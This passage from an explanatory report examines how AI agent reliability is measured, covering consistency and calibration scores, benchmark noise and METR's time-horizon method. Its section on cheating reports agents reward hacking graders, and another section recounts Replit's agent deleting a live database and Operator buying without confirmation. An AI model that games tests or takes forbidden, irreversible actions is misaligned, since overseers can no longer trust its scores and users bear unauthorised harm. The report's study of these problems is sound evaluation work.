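Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, which accounts for an average of 157 failures per program. The other 230 came mostly from one very bad program. Voting removed nearly all the failures that programs did not share, but only about a sixth of the shared ones, because 31% of trios included at least two of the 18 programs. None of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex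 agent failed on any input, so choosing the best agent would have worked better than voting. The experiment used a single specification, and another task could give quite different results.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues. Combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt. The paper recommends measuring the correlation directly, and again whenever a provider updates a model.

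### Can disagreement warn of a failure?

Disagreement can be a useful warning even when agreement is weak evidence of success. If two models disagree about whether to approve a refund, at least one of them must be wrong. But if the airline in the example at the start of this section sent staff only the requests on which the models disagreed, it would miss a fifth of the agent's mistakes with independent errors and three fifths with partly shared errors.

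None of these agent studies directly tested how well disagreement between different agents predicts failure, but the interception programs allow a rough estimate for one kind of mistake. If one of the 18 programs with the shared failures is compared with another of the 48 chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that the second program fails on the same inputs. If both then give the same wrong output, the comparison won't detect the mistake.

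Comparing outputs is harder for most agent tasks, since two correct bug fixes can look completely different. For refunds, an airline could compare the final state of a test copy of its booking system after each agent's run, as it could with repeated runs of one agent. To find out whether the comparison was worthwhile, it would need to run both agents on requests with known answers and compare how many failures their disagreements caught with how many it could catch by asking one agent how confident it was.

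## Do these scores measure anything that accuracy does not?

Measuring consistency and calibration takes many more runs than measuring a success rate, so an airline would want to know whether the scores are worth the extra money. A useful score should differ between agents that succeed equally often, stay about the same when measured again, and help predict how an agent will fail with real customers.

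### How accuracy limits the scores

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p−1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. For a given accuracy a, its minimum is (2a−1)², which occurs when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, like agent B. Its maximum is 1, which occurs when the agent either always or never solves each task, like agent A.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on a fraction a of its runs and always reports a as its confidence has a Brier score of a(1−a), even though its confidence doesn't help predict which runs will fail.

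| Accuracy | Possible range of outcome consistency | Brier score from always stating the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.36 to 1 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.81 to 1 | 0.05 |

An agent that improves from 50% to 95% accuracy will get better scores on both measures even if its failures remain completely unpredictable. Some apparent gains in reliability are therefore just gains in accuracy.

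The same link can hide an improvement, because it is hardest to do well on either score when accuracy is 50%. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.22 with 33% accuracy, and GPT-5.5 had 0.20 with 63%, an improvement of only 0.02. Giving the model's average accuracy as the confidence for every task would have scored 0.22 for GPT-5.2 and 0.23 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2's confidence was therefore no better than a constant, while GPT-5.5's was somewhat informative.

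Princeton's dashboard uses the Brier score alone to represent predictability. At least 12 of its 15 agents would have scored better if they had stated their own average accuracy as their confidence on every task. An agent can't know that average in advance, but a developer could measure it and give it to the agent.

Consistency can be adjusted for accuracy too. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. For pass-or-fail results with accuracy a and outcome consistency C, it is

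intraclass correlation = 1 − (1−C) / (4a(1−a))

This measure gives agent A a score of 1 and agent B a score of 0, whatever their accuracy. In Princeton's figures, the least accurate agent ranks fifth of 15 for outcome consistency but only about twelfth on this measure, because most of its consistency comes from failing so often. The top three agents on this measure are all among the four most accurate, so their consistency is not just a by-product of their accuracy.

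### The error in the preprint's formula

Rabanser and colleagues tried to remove the influence of accuracy from outcome consistency, but the formula in their preprint was faulty. A March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology* page shows that the formula divides the variance of a task's results by p(1−p) and subtracts the ratio from 1. The page describes p(1−p) as the largest variance possible at a success rate of p.

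For pass-or-fail results, however, p(1−p) is the variance. The formula calculated the variance by dividing by K−1 instead of K, where K is the number of runs, so the ratio was K/(K−1) on every task with mixed results. With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 and the score is −0.25, and the program raised negative scores to 0.

Replacing p(1−p) with 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate, fixed the formula. Princeton attributes the error to dividing by K−1, but dividing by K would have made the ratio exactly 1 for every task with mixed results, so those tasks would still have scored 0. The corrected formula no longer adjusts for the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues still describe all twelve of their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, which is incorrect for outcome consistency and the Brier score.

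### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The Princeton study's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency score, the robustness score, and 1 minus the Brier score. Across the 15 agents, it rises by about 0.026 for every 10 points of accuracy.

Much of that slow pace comes from the scale itself. Robustness already runs from 0.84 to 0.99, so it has little room to rise. If an agent always states its true average accuracy as its confidence, raising that accuracy from 50% to 80% improves its Brier score by 0.09, which adds only 0.03 to the overall score. An average of such scores would rise more slowly than accuracy even if developers were making good progress on reliability.

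The scores that accuracy does not constrain give better evidence. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures, can take any value at any accuracy between 0% and 100%, exclusive. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80%, has an AUROC of 0.54, tied for the lowest of the 15. On GAIA, discrimination stayed flat or got worse as models improved. The claim that reliability lags therefore holds for an agent's ability to pick out its own failures. The dashboard's average can't show whether reliability as a whole lags, or by how much.

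### Would more capable models be reliable anyway?

Separate reliability scores might be unnecessary for sufficiently capable models, which would be reliable as a matter of course. Rabanser and colleagues accept this logic but call it "practically vacuous" for today's imperfect agents. They compare it to arguing that a classifier that never makes a mistake is fair because it can't make more mistakes about one group than another.

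The dashboard's figures allow a rough test, using each score's correlation with accuracy across the 15 agents:

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Brier score, subtracted from 1 | 0.93 |
| AUROC | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |

Accuracy predicts overall reliability well, but this doesn't show that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, because the overall score includes the Brier score, which depends heavily on accuracy by construction. Accuracy correlates much less strongly with AUROC, though with 15 agents the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. The four agents with accuracies of 75% to 80% have AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75, so at that level accuracy is a poor guide to whether an agent can flag its own failures.

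The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is harder to interpret. Agents that nearly always fail are consistent, as are agents that nearly always succeed, so the relationship is U-shaped and a correlation understates it. The four most accurate agents are also the four most consistent. The argument that these scores measure nothing beyond accuracy is therefore stronger for consistency than for confidence.

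Reliability may also matter more for highly accurate agents than the reply implies. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refunds with 95% accuracy. If the first agent's confidence perfectly separates successes from failures, staff can catch every mistake by checking 50 cases. If the second reports 95% confidence every time, they have to check all 1,000. The dashboard's scale is too compressed to show this difference clearly. The two agents' predictability scores could be 1.00 and 0.95, whereas their AUROCs would be 1 and 0.5.

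### Agents with the same accuracy

Two agents on the dashboard each succeed in about 50% of runs, but their outcome consistency scores are 0.55 and 0.67. A rough calculation that treats the tasks as a random sample puts the gap at about twice its standard error. This suggests that consistency may measure something accuracy does not, but a search through 15 agents is likely to find a contrasting pair by chance.

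Agents with similar accuracy can differ in how many tasks they solve when given several attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined each model with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. On the R2E-Gym scaffold, Devstral-2 succeeded in 35.4% of runs at temperature 0, and DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% at temperature 1. With five attempts per task, Devstral-2 would solve about 60% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview about 53%.

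A developer who can test each fix and retry would prefer Devstral-2, although the success rates alone would hardly suggest it. Repeated runs can therefore show differences that accuracy misses. Whether a particular gap is real depends on how much the scores vary between measurements.

### How much scores change on a second run

Even the ordinary success rate is less stable than it appears on leaderboards. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs of the whole benchmark with the same set-up. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A new model that beats its predecessor by 2 points in a single run may have done so by chance.

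Small differences early in a run can decide the result. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. The run that went on to search a whole directory fixed the bug, while the one that searched a single file did not.

The noise in a benchmark score follows directly from the agent's outcome consistency. If results on different tasks vary independently, the standard deviation between runs of a benchmark with N tasks is

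σ = √((1−C) / 4N)

For an agent with a true outcome consistency of 0.7, this gives 1.2 points on 500 tasks, in line with what Bjarnason and colleagues observed. On the 26 verified airline tasks in τ-bench it gives 5.4 points, which is why the Princeton study needed several runs of each task. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports the same effect of benchmark size. When its developers tested one trained model twice, most scores moved by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but the score on a 50-task benchmark moved by about 11 points, equivalent to five or six tasks.

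More runs reduce the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two agents, at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

runs of the whole benchmark. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the experiment, that means 2 runs for a 5-point difference, 9 for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. Even 36 runs would only show which agent is better on those 500 tasks. A different set of tasks could favour the other one.

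An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repeats of a coding benchmark with the model GLM-5.1. The agent passed 15 of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall score still had a standard deviation of less than 1 point on a 100-point scale, because gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others.

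Overall rankings are more reliable than small differences in score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up existing programs, ranked eight agents in three separate rounds. The top two agents and the last kept their places in all three. Third and fourth place changed between rounds, as did fifth to seventh. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents switched order, and the agents in those pairs had similar scores. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concluded from public results for a range of agents that neighbouring ranks often do not establish which agent is better.

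Consistency and calibration scores need the same caution, and probably more. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how the success rate varies, but none of these studies repeated the full set of reliability measurements to see whether an agent would get the same consistency score or AUROC. AUROC in particular depends on very few runs when failures are rare.

### When a model does the grading

If a language model judges the runs, its inconsistency adds noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested this on answers to chat questions, where a judge decides which of two answers is better. Over ten repeats, the main judge changed some individual verdicts, but no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it overall. Most of the changes cancelled out over the 500 to 805 questions in each benchmark.

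*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separated the two kinds of noise for agents that work with images and tools. Across three complete reruns of a GPT-5.4 agent, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. When the judge graded one fixed set of runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points. The judge may cause much of the variation between runs, though three repeats are too few for a precise comparison. Neither kind of noise changed the ranking of the two models tested.

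Rabanser and colleagues' safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which reads each run, looks for broken rules and rates how serious the errors are. Repeating these judgements would not expose a bias that affects them all in the same way, such as the tendency of similar models to make the same mistakes. Such bias matters little for accuracy on τ-bench and GAIA, because a program compares the result with an answer key.

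Those scores also depend on where the researchers draw the line between grades of severity. Their prompt to GPT-4o defines a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, but their scoring rule treats the same rating as medium, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. Following the labels in the prompt would double the measured harm of, say, a leak of a customer's personal data that GPT-4o rated at 7. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score for a different reason, arguing that an average would hide rare catastrophes.

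### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys raise some reliability scores and lower others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving any task and always states 90% confidence. The table shows its expected scores on 50 tasks if all the keys are correct, and if 24 are wrong in a way that makes every run on those tasks fail.

| | All keys correct | 24 of 50 keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 47% |
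| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.43 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Outcome consistency (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Besides making a perfectly calibrated agent look overconfident, the wrong keys make it look more consistent, because it "fails" the faulty tasks every time.

This helps explain what happened when Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose for all agents, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them, but consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. The faults in τ-bench were more varied than in this example. Ambiguous instructions, for instance, could make results less consistent, so removing tasks that have them might raise one agent's consistency and lower another's.

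Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns that faulty benchmarks can distort reliability scores more severely than accuracy. That is too strong for calibration error. In the example, calibration error and accuracy both change by 43 points. If wrong answer keys only turn successes into failures and the agent's stated confidence stays the same, calibration error can't change by more points than accuracy does. The practical advice is still sound, since a calibration error of 0.43 would lead an airline to ignore confidence figures that were exactly right.

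### Scaffolds, temperature and weights

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce qualitatively different results. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote themselves, but only 34.9% with R2E-Gym. An airline that changes its agent's scaffold should treat it as a new agent and measure it again.

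Temperature had a less predictable effect. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 31.4% of runs at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both of its settings. Bjarnason and colleagues found no sign that temperature zero made the benchmark score more consistent, since it varied between runs at least as much as at the recommended settings. Testing at temperature zero may therefore understate how well some models perform in normal use, without making their results more consistent.

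The scores also depend on how the metrics are defined. The March copy of Princeton's methodology compares the actions in two runs using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while the final paper uses the divergence itself. A divergence of 0.09 gives a similarity of 0.70 under the first definition and 0.91 under the second. The March copy also counts only successful runs.

The overall ranking depends on which scores go into it. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton use the Brier score to represent predictability because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. If they used AUROC instead, the most accurate agent would fall from third to joint eighth, level with an agent that succeeds in 28% of runs. Neither choice is wrong, but they suit different purposes. For example, AUROC matters more to an airline that wants to know which refunds to check. Rabanser and colleagues advise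 users to look at the individual scores that matter for their purpose.

### Do the scores predict failures in use?

Rabanser and colleagues use three past incidents to argue that their metrics are useful in practice. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers match each incident to metrics that could have warned of it, such as harm severity for the deleted database and calibration for the chatbot, and conclude that systematic testing could have identified all three weaknesses before release.

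The researchers did not score any of the three systems, so this is an argument about what the metrics could have detected. With twelve metrics to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits an incident after it has happened. Some of the matches also depend on details of the failure. The researchers suggest that low outcome consistency would have revealed the chatbot's problem, but a chatbot that gave every business the same illegal advice would have a perfect consistency score.

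A score should at least carry over from one benchmark to another. In Princeton's results, scores for the same agent, such as GPT-5.5's for consistency, vary substantially between τ-bench and GAIA, and the researchers warn that results from a single benchmark can be misleading. An airline whose refunds resemble the τ-bench tasks might reasonably give that benchmark more weight, but it would still be guessing how closely its own customers and software resemble the simulated ones.

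A direct test would score several agents before release, record their failures in use, and check whether the scores predicted those failures better than the success rate did. An airline could try a small version with one agent by running each of last month's refund requests five times in a test copy of its booking system and noting which kinds of request gave mixed results. If those kinds went wrong more often this month than others with the same success rate in testing, consistency would have helped predict failures where the success rate did not.

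## How is the length of task that an agent can complete measured?

METR's time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person two hours. Most benchmarks have no such unit of difficulty, so their scores don't show the difference between an agent that succeeds on 60% of ten-minute refunds and one that succeeds on 60% of day-long software projects.

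### Timing the tasks

METR (2026) released its Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January of that year, with 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. The other five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR counts each as taking eight hours.

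*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and gave examples of the tasks. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a script to do it takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

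A program grades each run. For tasks that produce a score, such as how fast the agent's code runs, METR sets a pass mark at human level. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target that human participants also have to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

To find out how long tasks take, METR pays contractors with an average of about five years' experience to complete them as quickly as they can. The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which for two people is the square root of their times multiplied together. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

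Timing people takes a lot of work. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so almost half of them did not count towards the task lengths.

### Fitting the curve

METR chooses a scaffold for the agent using a small separate set of tasks, and then runs the agent on every task in the suite. It typically made eight runs per task in the data it analysed in March 2026, although its web page now describes six. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

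chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. The formula's graph is a logistic curve if task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance.

The fitting program finds the values of h and b that make the agent's observed results most probable. Because some tasks are closely related, it divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task in a family of four counts half as much as a task with no related tasks.

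Rearranging the formula gives the length of task at which the agent would succeed at any chosen rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/b) must equal 3.1/16, or 0.194. This gives a slope b of about 0.845. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.845, or about 1.8. Another agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.5 would have an 80% horizon of more than six hours.

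Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though the 80% figure depends more on whether the curve has the right shape. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks.

To get a 95% confidence interval for the horizon, METR's program draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of runs, allowing repeats each time. It fits the curve again and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The interval shows how much the horizon could change with a different selection of similar tasks. It does not account for errors in the human times.

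### From GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Agent's model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 h | Before the March 2026 correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2.8 to 12 h | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | After the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | After the correction |

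METR's fitting program had mistakenly penalised steep slopes, so it fitted curves that fell too gradually, according to METR's March 2026 post on its modelling choices. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the first two values in the table are probably somewhat too high.

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. By early March, after Opus 4.6's result of 12 hours, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

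Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Growth since 2024 looks faster. For that period, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days using the January suite and 109 days using the previous one. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper.

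The growth rate is still better established than any single horizon. Models tend to succeed on the same tasks, so a suite that is too easy for its stated lengths will raise all their horizons together, shifting the trend line up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR's stronger contractors tended to do the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones, and true growth could be faster than measured.

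### Does a doubled horizon mean a doubled ability?

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. Its author recovered a similar trend from each model's overall accuracy, without using results on individual tasks. A METR employee replied that other curves also produce an exponential trend, because the suite's task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

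These accounts agree that a steady rise in score becomes an exponential rise in the time horizon in hours. One commenter noted that, on the figures available at the time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% and GPT-5 about 70%, but Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon. Whether that counts as a large improvement depends on how well the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty for an agent.

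*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming that it rises by the same amount with every doubling. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

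The time a human needs to complete a task is a useful unit because it orders tasks by difficulty reasonably well and gives a result that people can understand. It is less suitable for claims such as "this agent is twice as capable as that one".

### What a 50% horizon does not mean

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would be expected to fail half the time on 16-hour tasks and would sometimes fail on much shorter ones, so an airline could not safely hand over every job that takes its staff less than 16 hours. In the January note for METR, one of the method's main authors warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. The same author points out that some tasks, where mistakes matter and are hard to detect, are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon does not halve the human work, because the remaining failures are likely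 to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

METR's task lengths can also be far longer than an insider would need, because its contractors are new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing issues in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times and were worse than predictions based on the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, a 12-hour task in METR's suite might take someone who knew the project between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

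An agent's horizon depends on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor visual perception. An agent with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of one to three minutes on such tasks. The January note estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The gap between software and screen-based tasks was measured on earlier models, and newer ones may have narrowed it, but a gap that large means an airline could not apply a software horizon to an agent that has to click through its booking screens.

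Task length does not always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's success rate. METR's author did not know why.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, require no knowledge of earlier conversations, and have results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates a success rate of 46% in October on two- to four-hour tasks from the company's own research, far below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest.

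Comparing horizons measured at different success rates also requires care. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a horizon for cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. As the worked example shows, an AISI figure of about three hours and a METR figure of 16 hours could describe the same level of ability. The two measurements would not be fully comparable even at the same success rate, because METR combines cybersecurity with software engineering and machine learning, and an agent may be much better at one of these than another.

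### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, but the strongest agents now succeed on most of the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. As an agent's 50% horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, the estimate depends more on how the curve extends past the data. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR has therefore warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

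Adding long tasks helps narrow the confidence interval. The January update raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 then performed close to the limit of what the new suite can measure, so its interval was wider, with an upper bound 5.5 times the estimate.

The original suite had the same problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that contained the leading models' horizons in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests.

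The critic suspects that Anthropic, the model's developer, had avoided training it on cybersecurity because of potential misuse. If so, the horizon partly reflected a choice of training material. The critic also warns that developers could raise their models' horizons, even unintentionally, by training on the few kinds of task that matter most, because descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public.

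A few tasks can greatly affect a model's measured horizon. In March 2026, METR recalculated 50% horizons without the 34 of its 228 tasks whose full statements and solutions are public. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Training on the published solutions could explain this jump. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program perform better.

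The results therefore look genuine, but the 12-hour estimate relies heavily on one type of work. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. For most models, the confidence interval already extends about a factor of two in either direction.

### Errors in the human times

METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours. The other 26 have estimated lengths. METR compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the task's true length. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at 12 hours could easily take a typical contractor four hours, or 48.

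Such errors do not simply cancel out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include some that ended up at the top of the list because their times were too high. An agent that solves them gets credit for more difficult work than it really did. METR estimated the size of this effect in two ways:

- It capped all task lengths at eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, which suggests that a few wildly exaggerated lengths do not explain the results.
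- It added extra random errors to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks.

The backward extension is very uncertain. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the Opus 4.6 horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR could not rule out any true reduction between 0% and 60%.

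Excluding failed human attempts creates a bias in the other direction. If one contractor finishes a task in six hours and another gives up after ten, METR records the task as six hours long, although the second attempt suggests that a typical person would need more time. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. This adjustment may be too large, because METR excluded failed attempts on the grounds that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

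The choice of average also affects the measured task length, because people's times on the same task vary widely. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make the estimated lengths about 25% longer on average. None of these choices is clearly right, but for the trend it matters most that METR makes the same choice for every model.

### When the agent cheats

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a mistake in the grading program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. In the January update, METR also repaired or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on.

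When a model cheats often, the way its cheating runs are scored can affect its measured horizon more than all the statistical choices. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs.

Counting such a run as a success gives the agent credit for work it did not do. Counting it as a failure can be too harsh, since an agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have completed honestly. Excluding the run avoids both assumptions, but can distort the suite if the agent cheats mostly on the harder tasks. The two larger figures are also far longer than the longest task in the suite, so they depend on extending the curve to lengths for which METR has no results. The cheating itself matters more to an airline, because an agent that cheats a grader might also find ways around a refund policy.

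### Longer and more open-ended tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new round of METR evaluations focused on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

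In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people.

Models made some progress on designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful.

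Tasks like these are closer to real research, but METR can add longer tasks and still struggle to establish a trend if success depends on a person's opinion of the result. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

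## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

A 50% time horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length. If an airline's agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, the airline might want to know how often the agent would succeed on a one-hour job, or how short a job must be for the agent to succeed 99% of the time. Both answers depend on the shape of the curve, and several shapes fit METR's results about equally well.

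### A constant risk of failure

Survival analysis is the statistics of how long things last before they fail. A survival curve gives the chance that something has not failed by time t. The hazard rate is the chance that it fails in the next short interval, given that it has lasted until t. Ord (2025) applied these ideas to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, with t as the time a human would need for the task.

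Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant, so that every extra minute of human work adds the same risk of failure. The chance of success is then

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of ten hours succeeds on 50% of ten-hour tasks, 25% of twenty-hour tasks and 12.5% of thirty-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

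A constant hazard would arise if a long task were a chain of smaller ones that all had to succeed. This chain structure also explains why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to complete a two-day task. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days. The explanation assumes that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

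Ord judged from the graphs that this curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He left a formal comparison for later work. He also noted that the 50% and 80% horizons of leading models had both been doubling about every seven months, which is what a hazard rate halving at that pace would produce. This is weaker support for a constant hazard rate, because any curve that extended to longer tasks over time without changing shape would produce the same pattern.

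### A risk that falls with task length

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

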